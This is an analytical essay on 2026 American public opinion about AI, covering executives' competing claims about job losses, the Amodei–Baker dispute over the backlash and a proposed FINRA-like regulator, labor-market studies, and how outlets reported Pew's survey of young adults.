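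Zuckerberg also attached a condition, writing that "people and the economy will have a much harder transition" if the labs that focus on automating office work take the lead. He presented Meta as the main company building AI for individuals and said that most other labs were building it for companies, governments and other institutions. His optimism therefore depended on his own company doing well. The headline of Fore (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg says the future will have an ‘abundance of jobs’*, omitted the condition and was more definite than Zuckerberg, who had written only that there were reasons to be optimistic about such an abundance. According to ITPro, he had earlier suggested that AI would make some roles obsolete, particularly in entry-level software engineering.

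### The warnings people had already heard

These assurances followed a year of warnings from the same industry. In the most famous, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He also accused AI companies and the government of "sugar-coating" what was coming.

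Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei repeated the forecast in a January 2026 essay, again giving it one to five years. Counted from his first statement in May 2025, that period ends in May 2030. It is too early to say he was wrong, although unemployment was still well below 10% when he repeated the forecast.

By May 2026 Amodei's emphasis had shifted. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described him as "changing the narrative". But later that month, the same week Altman spoke in Sydney, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican there was "a real possibility" that AI would displace human labor on a very large scale. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) compared the two appearances and concluded that companies, policymakers and the public could hardly know what to expect.

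Gioino pointed out that both Amodei and Altman had softened their predictions ahead of their companies' stock market listings. OpenAI was preparing to file for a listing within weeks of the Sydney talk and, according to Reuters, might seek a valuation of $1 trillion. The timing suggests a financial motive but doesn't prove one. Either man could also have sincerely changed his mind if he had expected large job losses by 2026 and not seen them.

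### Layoffs that companies blamed on AI

By late May, HSBC, Amazon, Standard Chartered and Comyn's own Commonwealth Bank had all told staff that AI was replacing some of them. When Standard Chartered announced more than 7,000 job cuts over four years, its chief executive, Bill Winters, said the bank was replacing "lower-value human capital" with technology. He later apologized for the phrase.

The firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts announced job cuts in the United States and records the reasons employers give. Shibu (2026), in *CEOs Are Blaming AI for Layoffs*, reported that employers had cited AI for 49,135 cuts from January to late May 2026, compared with about 55,000 in all of 2025, which means the monthly pace had more than doubled.

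These figures are not a reliable count of jobs lost to AI. AI washing would make the total too high, since executives who hired too many people may prefer to blame technology. But some companies have reason to leave AI out of their announcements, especially after the reaction to Winters, and the count also misses jobs that employers decide not to fill. Both omissions would make the total too low, and the figures don't show whether they outweigh the effect of AI washing.

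Even if accurate, the numbers are small for a country where employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in an ordinary month. The Goldman Sachs estimate Gioino cited, that AI was eliminating about 16,000 US jobs a month, is also small. It amounts to 192,000 jobs a year, or roughly one for every 900 members of the labor force. Losses of that size matter a great deal to the people affected but would be hard to detect in the national unemployment rate.

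### What the employment data show

The Budget Lab at Yale University has looked for such an effect in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. The lab checked whether the mix of occupations was changing unusually fast and whether people from jobs with high exposure to AI were staying unemployed longer. It found no significant difference on either measure from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 through March 2026. Fortune quoted the lab's director, Martha Gimbel, as seeing no "major macroeconomic effects" so far.

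Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, also wrote in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Fortune (2026) presented this as a rebuttal of his chief executive, Dario Amodei. But the two were mostly discussing different periods, since McCrory described what had happened so far and Amodei had forecast what might happen by about 2030.

These findings support Altman's statement that a general collapse had not arrived. They give less support to his specific point about entry-level office jobs, where the evidence is more worrying. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, by the Harvard researchers Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), uses résumés and job postings covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. It counts firms as adopters if they had advertised for people to build generative AI into their operations. Starting in early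 2023, junior employment at adopting firms fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The decline came mostly from adopters hiring fewer juniors rather than dismissing more of them.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford study, found a similar pattern in payroll records from ADP. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI saw a 13% relative decline in employment, after allowing for anything that affected a whole firm at once, such as a fall in sales. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

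Both studies were observational, and the firms that chose to adopt AI may already have been planning to hire fewer juniors. Software companies, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates around the time ChatGPT appeared. The Stanford team's comparison within firms accounts for part of this problem, but not for a general weakening of demand for junior programmers.

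The two studies conflict less with the Yale results than they seem to. People in their early twenties in occupations highly exposed to AI are a small part of the labor force, so their employment could fall by 13% without much effect on national totals. Layoff counts also leave out graduates who were never hired. Huang could therefore be right that executives blame AI for layoffs it did not cause, and AI could still be reducing young people's opportunities.

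Other widely quoted figures are weaker evidence. The Miami Herald cited a report by the investment firm SignalFire that large technology companies were hiring nearly 50% fewer new graduates than before the pandemic. That comparison starts several years before ChatGPT, so it includes much that is unrelated to AI. The same article cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study finding that AI could already do work equal to 11.7% of the US labor market. That figure measures what AI can technically do. Employers may not use it for that work, and those that do may give their staff other tasks.

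Bezos's and Zuckerberg's predictions are hard to test because neither man gave a date. A labor shortage would cause unfilled vacancies and rising wages in the occupations where AI is most used. The Harvard and Stanford results suggest the opposite for the youngest workers in those occupations.

### Why the reassurance might not reassure

People who had followed these statements had reason to be skeptical, because each of the four men stood to gain if the public felt relaxed about AI. Nvidia sells the chips, and Bezos gave his June 11 interview to announce that his AI company Prometheus was raising $12 billion. Self-interest doesn't make a claim false, and it can also explain some of the warnings. Sorkin put it to Bezos that AI companies must deliver extraordinary productivity gains to justify their valuations, and a prediction that AI will soon do half of all entry-level office work also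 promotes the product. A listener could reasonably discount both the reassurances and the warnings, but would then be uncertain about jobs rather than reassured.

Altman's candor may also have worked against him, because he asked people to believe his new forecast about jobs while telling them that his old one had been badly off. Comyn, who was interviewing him, had been more cautious. In an article from around the time of the conference, quoted in HCAMag's *CBA chief Matt Comyn warns against 'false reassurance' on AI job losses*, Comyn wrote that it would not be fair to pretend that "every role can be preserved".

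The executives also talked mostly about total jobs, whereas people worry about themselves and their families. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Gioino cited, half of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. More jobs nationwide in five years would not help a household pay its rent this year. Huang came close to acknowledging this problem in a June 16 interview with the Associated Press. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says society needs 'new social norms'* (Boak, 2026) reported that he compared AI to the automobile and said society had learned to live with cars by building sidewalks and crosswalks and keeping children out of the street. His comparison implies that cars did harm while people were still adapting.

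TechRadar judged that the effort to calm people "hasn't been very effective". Pew's data can't establish this. Pew conducted its interviews in June, after Altman, Huang and Bezos had spoken but six weeks before Zuckerberg's essay, and it had last asked about jobs in 2024. Expectations of job losses might have risen further if the executives had said nothing.

The Annenberg panel comes closer to a test, because three of the four statements came between its two surveys or during the second. Its members' expectations of AI's impact on the country hardly changed. But the question about impact covered much more than jobs, and the center did not ask whether anyone had heard what Altman, Huang or Bezos said. To measure the effect of reassurance, a pollster would need to show the statements to a randomly chosen half of a sample and then ask everyone the same question about jobs.

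## Dario Amodei's August 15 post and the dispute over who caused the backlash

In mid-August, the investor Gavin Baker complained that warnings from one executive, Dario Amodei, had alarmed people and helped turn Americans against AI and the data centers that run it, harming the whole industry. Amodei rarely posts on social media, but he replied at length on X on Saturday, August 15, three days before Pew released its figures.

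### Baker's complaint

Baker, managing partner of the investment firm Atreides Management, began with a secondhand story on the *All-In* podcast. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reported him saying that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might someday be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*, Baker thanked an Anthropic employee who also denied it, then turned to what he called the "larger issue". He wrote that serious people in Silicon Valley believed the story because it matched Amodei's public messaging.

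Baker's argument about that messaging doesn't depend on the story. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Says He’s Not an AI Pessimist* quotes him as writing that Amodei had "lost the argument" over regulation and should try to be "a more positive advocate for his own industry" as the future head of one of the world's most important companies. Baker thought the push for regulation could feed opposition to data centers. He wanted Amodei to talk more about benefits such as medical advances while staying open to regulation if it proved necessary.

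Baker also worried that public hostility was making business harder for AI companies and endangering America's lead in the technology. He manages money for a living, and a backlash that blocks new data centers can lower the value of AI investments.

### Amodei's answer

The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced the post's paragraph on public opinion. In it, Amodei agreed that the public has a negative view of AI and called this "a big problem". He denied that his own messaging had been disproportionately negative and that warnings from him or any other AI leader were the main cause of the public's view.

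Amodei said his writing had been "about equally balanced between risks and benefits", and mentioned *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on how AI could transform the world for the better. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also complained that people cut his interviews into gloomy clips to attract attention. This is a reasonable defense of his intentions, but it does little to show that his messaging didn't contribute to the backlash. If the clips reach more people than the essays, most people have heard a gloomier message than the one in his writing.

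He then argued that the backlash is "fundamentally a crisis of trust". Ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry, he wrote, and suspect them of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He traced this distrust back decades and called AI "just the latest iteration". He concluded that "actually curing cancer" would win trust back, but a "glitzy marketing campaign" would not. Talk of AI curing cancer now sounds like a cliché, he wrote, and strikes most people as dishonest. He told Baker to drop the subject of messaging, and said it would be fairer to complain that AI companies, including his own, "haven't yet delivered on our big promises".

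Ma also reported that Anthropic was doing more work in biology and medicine, where Amodei saw "early glimmers" of results. In the meantime, Amodei planned to avoid empty promises and keep talking about the risks, because he thought honesty was at least as good for public trust as ignoring dangers that people already sense.

Amodei and Baker disagreed less about causes than they appeared to in the argument on X. Baker said the warnings had contributed to the backlash and Amodei said they were not its primary cause, and both could be right. Amodei's account also has a gap, because if the distrust is decades old, AI companies' failure to deliver cannot have created it and at most explains why they haven't escaped it.

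Amodei had a lot of money at stake in how people received the post. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, which investors had valued at $965 billion, had filed for a stock market listing. By August its backers expected a $2 trillion valuation in October, according to The Next Web's *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, put Amodei's own fortune at $15.5 billion.

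An executive in that position would not normally volunteer that his company has yet to keep its promises, which makes the admission more believable. But "yet" also implies to investors that the benefits are coming. The Next Web noted that the price rested almost entirely on what the technology would do later, and that the listing would come before even the "early glimmers".

### A regulator modeled on FINRA

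Amodei devoted the first half of the post to regulation. He endorsed an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an AI regulator like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The firms it regulates fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it.

Critics of such plans fear regulatory capture, in which an industry's biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. In July, Axios described Hassabis, Altman and Amodei as converging on regulation. It pointed out that their companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers did not.

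Amodei replied that people were offering a "false choice" between regulation that concentrates AI in a few hands and a free market that spreads it widely. He argued that fair institutions can also spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and spare smaller ones, and gave the example of SB 53, a California law with a $500 million threshold. He also cited *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter he had signed. According to Willison, the letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing "automated AI development". Amodei said his preferred version would slow only the very best models, which would hurt companies like his own and help those catching up.

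Amodei conceded that AI tends to concentrate power whatever the rules are, because the best models need enormous computing resources. He thought releasing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, helps only somewhat, since power then shifts toward whoever owns the most chips.

Amodei also rejected Baker's claim that he had lost the argument. The Trump administration reportedly planned to test the most advanced models before release, whereas six months earlier most of the industry had been trying to block state regulation with no federal rules to replace it. Amodei believed the tests would extend to open-weight models as their capabilities approached those of the most advanced models. But Benzinga cited a report from earlier in August that the White House had told companies it would exempt open-weight models.

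David Sacks, a venture capitalist, co-host of *All-In* and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to any such agency. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. He wrote that new models would have to wait for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same constraints. He summed up the dispute by saying that Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while his own side considered it "too powerful to centralize". Sacks invests in startups, so he has a financial reason to oppose rules that large companies can meet more easily than startups can.

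Kahn, who edits Fortune's AI coverage, answered that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. He added that China's rules on labeling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's. The restaurant example shows that regulation and competition can coexist. It is weaker evidence about delay, because a restaurant doesn't need approval for each new dish, while an AI company might have to wait for approval of each new model.

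The All-In Podcast returned to the post in its August 21 episode, *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026). The hosts discussed an alternative based on Hollywood's film ratings, which the studios' own association runs without reporting to the government. They still blamed Amodei's warnings for public fear, but they came close to his view when they discussed inequality and distrust of corporations, particularly those in Silicon Valley, as sources of resentment.

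It is unclear whether a FINRA-like body would make people trust AI more. The industry would fund it and the government would oversee it, and most adults in Pew's February survey lacked confidence in both. In CNBC's August poll, young people were split mainly between wanting the federal government or an independent expert body to set the rules. The reported results don't show how many would support a regulator funded by AI companies.

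### Whether cures would be enough

An OpenAI employee gave the most direct reply to "actually curing cancer." According to The Next Web, she argued that drug companies produce medical advances all the time and are still among the least trusted businesses. She wrote that people would also judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying, secrecy, how they share the gains and who ends up with the power. She works for Anthropic's main competitor, but her example shows that useful results don't guarantee trust. Drug companies might still be even less popular without those advances.

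Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who has since co-founded an AI company, thought the answer was AI that is "widely available, shared, and open". Anthropic does not release the weights of its frontier models, so he was asking it to give up a central part of its business.

TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says people think governments are using AI* agreed that trust was the problem but attributed the distrust to things already happening. Its writer described problems that a cancer drug would not make less worrying: police officers using license-plate camera networks to stalk former partners, automated systems sending traffic fines to the wrong drivers, and immigration agents tracking people with Palantir's software.

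Three weeks before the post, two Brookings Institution researchers argued that better publicity would not win over young people. Stewart and Tanner (2026), in *Policy—not PR—will determine Gen Z’s trust in AI*, wrote that executives who had begun playing down layoffs were misdiagnosing the problem. Like Amodei, they thought the distrust predated AI, and they attributed much of it to social media. But they wanted binding protections for workers, intellectual property and the environment. They thought voluntary gestures, such as technology companies' pledges to cover their data centers' electricity costs, were unlikely to be enough.

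Amodei's remedy leaves out much of what they list. A cure for cancer would be wonderful for patients and their families, but it would not lower anyone's electricity bill, pay an illustrator whose work a company used to train a model, or help a graduate find a first job. An AI capable of curing cancer could probably also do a good deal of office work, which would give the 71% of adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs more reason to expect it.

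Stewart and Tanner supported their claim that young people have real grievances better than their claim that policy would restore young people's trust. They cited no example of a new law making people more confident in a technology. Many of these young people also distrust the government that would have to pass and enforce the protections. Microsoft gives Brookings unrestricted funding, though Brookings says donations do not influence its findings.

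### The comparison with airlines

Ten days after the post, Fortune published an argument closer to Baker's. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) wrote that when Anthropic presents itself as the safe AI company, it reminds people that AI might be dangerous. She reported that by the 1930s, airlines avoided showing mountains, night flights or maintenance work in their advertisements because these might make readers think of a crash. Pan Am departed from this practice in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people. An aviation security expert described the episode as the moment when the industry gave up the word "safe" for good.

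Gioino thought Anthropic was repeating the mistake in a television advertisement called "There's hope in hard questions". It showed a burning house, facial recognition being used on a crowd, and rows of tombstones while a voice asked, "Can AI be trusted?" Sam Altman said he had mistaken it for satire.

Such images plausibly frighten people, but Gioino reported no measurement of how viewers reacted. The history she describes also only partly fits Anthropic. Pan Am promised safety that it could not guarantee, which is more like promising a cure for cancer than warning about a risk. Airlines could stop talking about crashes partly because regulators and investigators kept working to prevent them, and because passengers could see that planes nearly always landed safely, whereas AI companies have no comparable record.

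The article better explains why Anthropic talks about danger. Amodei had told Fortune that safety was the company's "highest-level focus", and its reputation for safety reassured corporate customers that its models were less risky than competitors'. The warnings may be sincere, but they also help Anthropic sell to businesses, even if they put off the general public.

### What the surveys can check

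Each explanation of the backlash implies something about when concern should have risen and among whom. The table also includes job fears, which many journalists treated as the obvious cause.

| Explanation | Expected timing | Expected age pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings from AI leaders | Jumps after prominent warnings | Similar rises at all ages, or larger ones among people the warnings describe |
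| Long-standing distrust | High from the start, then moving with trust | Highest among those who trust technology companies least |
| Promises not kept | Slow growth as benefits fail to appear | Largest rise among those who expected most |
| Fear for jobs | Growth as hiring weakens | Highest among those with most to lose |

Pew's annual surveys offer some support for Baker's account of the early rise in concern. Between December 2022 and August 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, which suggests a cause that reached everyone at about the same time. In May 2023, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But millions of people also first tried ChatGPT during those months, and Pew's data cannot separate its effect from that of the statement.

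Pew's later surveys give less support to the claim that Amodei's warnings raised public concern. He gave his most famous warning, about entry-level office jobs, in May 2025. Pew surveyed people a few weeks later and found no more concern than the previous August. After another year of similar warnings, concern was up only 2 points. If the warnings were raising concern across the country, something else must have been lowering it by almost as much.

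Amodei's warnings could still have affected young people, whose concern rose 16 points between 2024 and 2026. A warning about entry-level jobs applies mostly to them. But young people could have reached the same view on their own while looking for work, since the Stanford and Harvard studies found employers cutting back on junior staff. The age pattern therefore fits Baker's explanation and the job-market explanation equally well.

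Amodei's explanation does not fully account for the timing. The distrust he describes goes back decades, yet in 2021 only 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, so distrust alone cannot explain the jump two years later. It could explain why people reacted badly once ChatGPT made AI part of ordinary life.

The differences by age also don't fully match the distrust explanation. Stewart and Tanner cited a 2023 Brookings analysis which found that the youngest group had lost confidence in large technology companies faster than any other. But in Pew's survey that year, concern about AI was lowest among people under 30 and highest among those over 65. If distrust did turn young people against AI, the effect took several years to appear.

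Pew could run a better test with data it already has. Between 2024 and February 2026, the share of adults with little or no confidence in AI companies rose 6 points among Democrats and fell 7 points among Republicans. If distrust drives concern, concern should have risen among Democrats and fallen among Republicans over roughly the same period. The August release broke its results down only by age, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

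Gallup's April survey offers a little evidence of disappointment. Excitement about AI had fallen 18 points in a year among young people who use it every day, the group that knows best what the products can do. But Gallup did not ask whether AI had fallen short of its promises, so their excitement may have fallen for other reasons.

None of the four explanations accounts for the fall in concern since 2023 among people aged 50 to 64, who heard the same warnings as everyone else and have not seen the promised cures either.

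Baker's claim about data centers is easier to examine because the Annenberg center asked about them in both its spring and summer 2026 surveys. Between the two, opposition to a new data center nearby rose 12 points among adults, while the share expecting AI to harm the country hardly changed. If frightening talk about AI had caused the new opposition, views of AI should have worsened too.

A likelier cause is that data centers had become a prominent issue in their own right. Silver (2026), in *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, found that Google searches for "data center" were about 3.5 times their 2025 level and almost 10 times their 2024 level. He thought people were directing a more general uncertainty about AI at data centers. Platformer (2026) named the fear of losing one's job to AI as a primary anxiety behind the opposition. Job fears can explain only part of the opposition among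 young adults. In Annenberg's spring survey, 58% of those under 30 opposed a local data center, but only 29% were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

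## How American and technology media reported the Pew findings

Pew published its release three days after Amodei's post. Most outlets that covered it reported the main percentages correctly. They differed more in the words they used to describe the public's mood and in the other material they presented alongside Pew's numbers.

McClain and Park used mild language, calling young adults "wary" of AI and mentioning their "skepticism". Axios's August 18 headline, about fading optimism, was similarly mild. A day later, Stan (2026) replaced Pew's "concerned" with "worried" in *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*. On August 21, Tangermann (2026) wrote on the technology site Futurism that more than half of people under 30 were "more fearful than excited", in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*.

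The Washington Post, also on August 18, used the strongest word, "hate", in its headline. The news-tracking site PULSE reused that headline as the title of its own page, *Young Americans really hate AI. These two charts show how much* (2026). Under it, PULSE listed a Business Insider story headlined "One Chart Shows a Big Warning Sign for the Future of AI". Modern Action's *Survey Reveals Young Americans' Skepticism Toward AI* (2026) summarized the Post's story but used Pew's milder word.

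Other outlets reported the findings more plainly. TechSpot (2026) spent most of its story on the national percentages, and Retail Customer Experience's *More than half of young consumers wary of AI* (2026), written for the retail trade, was only a few sentences long. The table compares five of the stories.

| Outlet | Figures it stressed | Explanation for the mood | What it added to Pew's text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
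| Axios, August 18 | 55% of under-30s more concerned, up 24 points since 2021 | Job fears, fed by alarming headlines and predictions | A Generation Lab figure on lost jobs, graduate unemployment, Wall Street's mood |
| TechRadar, August 19 | 71% expecting fewer jobs, up from 64% | Fear of job replacement | Remarks by four executives |
| TechSpot, August | 52% of all adults more concerned, up from 37% | Job loss, and among the young, harm to creativity and relationships | Pew figures from 2025 on creativity and problem solving |
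| Tangermann, August 21 | 52% of all adults more concerned, up from 37% | The industry's own messaging, and AI's effects on work, the environment and human connection | CNBC's poll on trust in executives |
| Retail Customer Experience, August 28 | "More than half" of young adults more concerned | None | Nothing |

### Job loss as the "number one fear"

TechRadar called job replacement the "number one fear" in its headline and the biggest fear "for most people" in its text. TechSpot more cautiously called it "a leading worry among concerned citizens". Neither description comes from the new survey. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which gives the release's exact questions and results, contains no ranking of fears and no question about why people felt concerned. It also notes that Pew was holding back other questions from the same survey, so reporters in August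 had only a small part of what Pew had asked.

The idea may have come from McClain and Park, who wrote that job loss was "one of the top reasons" for concern in 2021. TechSpot's wording paraphrases that fairly but is five years out of date. TechRadar's wording doesn't fit Pew's later results, since job loss came sixth among the seven worries Pew had people rate in August 2024.

TechRadar also wrote that job replacement was "the main concern for a majority" of people over 65, but Pew had found only that 63% of them expected fewer jobs. A retired teacher might expect AI to eliminate many jobs but worry more about scammers imitating her grandson's voice.

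In its 2024 surveys, Pew asked the public and AI experts whether they expected fewer jobs and how concerned they were about job loss. Among the public, 64% expected fewer jobs and 56% were extremely or very concerned. Among the experts, 39% expected fewer jobs and 25% were that concerned. The two answers are clearly related, but at least 8% of the public and 14% of the experts expected fewer jobs without being highly concerned.

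Axios gave readers useful context that Pew had not supplied. It was the only outlet in the table to warn that fear of job loss might exceed the actual losses. Under the label "Reality check", it reported that AI job losses "happen far less often than people think". It added that remote work and employers' reluctance to train inexperienced people might explain some of the weak hiring of young office workers.

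But Axios had just reported that 27% of young adults believed they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, which could leave readers with the opposite impression. Its earlier story on the same poll had reported that 3% said they had lost a job themselves and 24% said they knew someone who had. Three percent of the 1,075 respondents is about 32 people. The August 18 story gave only the 27% total.

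Axios also reported that unemployment among college graduates under 29 had risen from 3.1% before the pandemic to 3.7% since 2022. The increase amounts to six more unemployed people for every thousand of these graduates in the labor force. It began before ChatGPT existed, so on its own it is weak evidence about AI's effect.

Axios also claimed in its "reality check" that alarming headlines and predictions of a job-loss "bloodbath" were "clearly influencing the bad vibes". Gavin Baker had made a similar argument about Amodei a few days earlier, and it may be true. But Pew did not ask where people had got their expectations, and Axios cited no other evidence that headlines had shaped them. Axios had itself published the most famous of these predictions, Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs, in May 2025, so it was in effect describing its own influence, which it did not mention.

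### Mistakes in the numbers

TechRadar reported that 63% of people under 30 feared job replacement in 2024, compared with 73% in 2026. Pew's figure for 2024 was 61%. The writer probably read the wrong cell in Pew's table, where 63% is the 2026 figure for people aged 65 and older. The error reduces the rise from 12 points to 10, which hardly matters because under-30s still had the largest increase of any age group. TechRadar also called Jeff Bezos the chief executive of Amazon, a job he left in 2021.

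Retail Customer Experience made a more serious mistake. It reported that more than half of young adults were more concerned than excited, "an increase from 37% in 2021", and that 9% were more excited and 37% equally both. All three percentages are for adults of all ages. Among adults under 30, 31% were more concerned than excited in 2021.

A shop owner who read the article would have got roughly the right idea of young people's mood in 2026 but would have underestimated how fast it had changed. The error was easy to make because the headline of Pew's release was about young adults, while its first chart and first bold sentence were about everyone.

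TechSpot wrote that age "no longer seems to play a role" in worry about job loss. That is nearly right for people under 65, since 72% to 74% of each age group expected fewer jobs. Among people 65 and older, 63% did, which McClain and Park described as "a bit less likely". It would have been more accurate to say that young people no longer differed from the middle-aged.

It also added a finding from Pew's September 2025 report that 61% of young adults thought AI could harm the ability to think creatively. In the August release, however, young adults were as likely to say that chatbots helped their own creativity as hurt it. They seem to have been more worried about AI's effect on other people's creativity than on their own.

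### A rise that mostly happened by 2023

Several outlets gave the impression that national concern was still rising quickly. Axios ended its story by describing Americans as "warier about the technology than ever". Tangermann wrote that AI skepticism was "skyrocketing". A news site for IT professionals reported that public distrust had reached a record high.

But the share of adults who were more concerned than excited had been just as high in 2023. Axios could point to the share who were more excited than concerned, which at 9% was the lowest Pew had recorded, but the drop from 2025 was only one percentage point, well within the margin of error. Axios could also point to rising expectations of job loss, although Pew had published only two readings on that question.

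Part of the problem was that Axios, TechRadar, TechSpot and Tangermann all compared 2026 with 2021, as Pew's own summary did. Someone who saw only those two figures would naturally imagine a steady climb instead of one large jump by 2023. "Skyrocketing" fits adults under 30 much better than adults overall. Axios built its story around the younger group, but it mentioned neither the flat national trend nor the falling concern among people aged 50 to 64.

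Tangermann concluded from the national rise "that the more people see of AI, the less they trust it", but Pew's question wasn't about trust. The timing doesn't fit the explanation either. According to The Next Web, the share of adults using AI chatbots grew from roughly a third in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. National concern barely changed over roughly the same period. Gallup's spring survey of people aged 14 to 29 also found much less anger among daily users than among people who never used AI. Because people who dislike AI tend to avoid it, that comparison can't show that using AI makes people like it, but it also doesn't support the idea that contact with AI turns people against it.

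### How the coverage set industry against public

Reporters described a gap between the technology industry and the public that McClain and Park had not described. McClain and Park named no executives, and they presented AI's effect on jobs as a debate between experts who think it threatens employment and others who think it creates work.

Reporters had been covering public hostility to AI for months before Pew published its findings. In May, Harrison Dupré's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology* described a "serious mismatch between public sentiment and corporate excitement". The same month, Axios reported that the lab executives who were surprised by the public's mood considered AI as inevitable as the rise of the internet. McClain and Park's release linked to a news story about students booing AI at commencement ceremonies, as an example of young adults' skepticism making headlines.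 Earlier coverage thus helped shape how Pew introduced its findings, and the findings then gave reporters new numbers for similar stories.

Axios drew the contrast in its closing sentence, saying that Wall Street "might be pumped" about AI while Americans were wary. It gave no figure for what investors thought. The two attitudes can also be compatible. An investor in an AI company is betting that it will make money, and one way it could do so is by doing work that employers now pay people to do. Someone could expect their shares to rise and worry about their daughter's job for the same reason.

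TechRadar gave the contrast much more space. About a third of its story consists of remarks by Altman, Huang, Bezos and Zuckerberg, which it presented as efforts to "calm the fears". The story was labeled as news, but this part reads more like a column. TechRadar called Zuckerberg's essay "near-incomprehensible" and said "no one knows" what the new industries Bezos promised will be.

All four men had made their remarks before Pew released its findings, so none was responding to them. TechRadar said Altman had spoken "earlier this year", but it gave no dates for the others and used the present tense for the group, who "are doing their best". A reader could easily conclude that the executives had hurried to reassure people after Pew published alarming numbers.

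The IT news site similarly linked the findings to Amodei. It described a growing disconnect between Silicon Valley and the public, then reported that Amodei had acknowledged the friction and said the industry had yet to deliver on its promises. His comments were relevant to the findings, but he made them to Baker three days before Pew published the figures.

The choice of executives mattered as much as the dates. TechRadar quoted four people who thought fears about jobs were exaggerated, and left out Amodei and Chris Olah, who had warned of very large losses. Tangermann made almost the opposite complaint, that the industry had a pleasant story to tell about freeing people from drudgery and had spoiled it with "fearmongering" and "out-of-touch outbursts". One article made the industry seem foolishly soothing and the other made it seem foolishly alarming. Each writer could have defended his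 description with real quotations, because executives had said both kinds of thing. "The industry" is therefore a poor thing to compare with a national survey, since each writer picked the executives who suited his story, while Pew used a random sample.

Tangermann followed Pew's result for under-30s with CNBC's poll on whether young adults trusted AI executives. TechRadar had covered that poll five days before its Pew story, in an article whose headline mentioned "the billionaires that keep telling us" to love AI. Citing the two surveys together adds a question about the people in charge, which Pew's release lacks, but it also combines a survey that has a well-documented random sample with one whose sampling is much less clear.

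That difference can matter a great deal for young respondents. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of American opinion about AI for the research publication Our World in Data, leaving out every poll that lets people sign themselves up. To show the risk, he cited one such poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to its randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. Generation Lab's sample may not have this weakness, but neither Axios nor Tangermann told readers that the two kinds of poll might not be equally reliable.

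### Whether "hate" is the right word

The Post claimed in its headline that young Americans "really hate" AI and that charts could show how much. Pew's question doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so it can't support either claim. Even if every concerned respondent hated AI, the headline would apply to a little over half of young adults.

Headlines often use "hate" loosely to mean dislike, and the word was already common in coverage of AI. In May, Harrison Dupré wrote that Americans "really hate AI", and Axios announced a "hate wave". Axios cited YouGov polling in which negative views of AI had risen from 34% to just over 50% in three years. That is a large change, but a negative view is much weaker than hatred.

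A poll can measure how many people hate AI only if it offers a strong enough answer. Roser found one that did, an October 2026 Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults in which 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Ipsos surveyed adults of all ages, two months after the Post's story, and some people might consider AI extremely bad for society without hating it. Still, if roughly one adult in six chose the harshest answer available, a sizable minority probably hates AI. Gallup's finding that 31% of young people felt angry about AI also suggests this.

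Ipsos's numbers do support part of what the Post implied. Among people with extreme opinions, negative views outnumbered positive ones by more than eight to one. A headline saying that young people who feel strongly about AI mostly dislike it would have been easier to defend.

Roser also showed that Pew's format affects how rare enthusiasm appears. TechSpot stressed that "only nine percent" of adults were more excited than concerned, but Pew offered a middle answer, and 37% chose it. Quinnipiac's March poll found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected more good. Some of the gap between 9% and 34% must come from the difference in questions, since people may believe AI will do good on balance and still feel uneasy about it. But many of those who told Pew they felt "equally concerned and excited" would presumably lean one way if they had to, and a fair number of them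 would lean toward AI.

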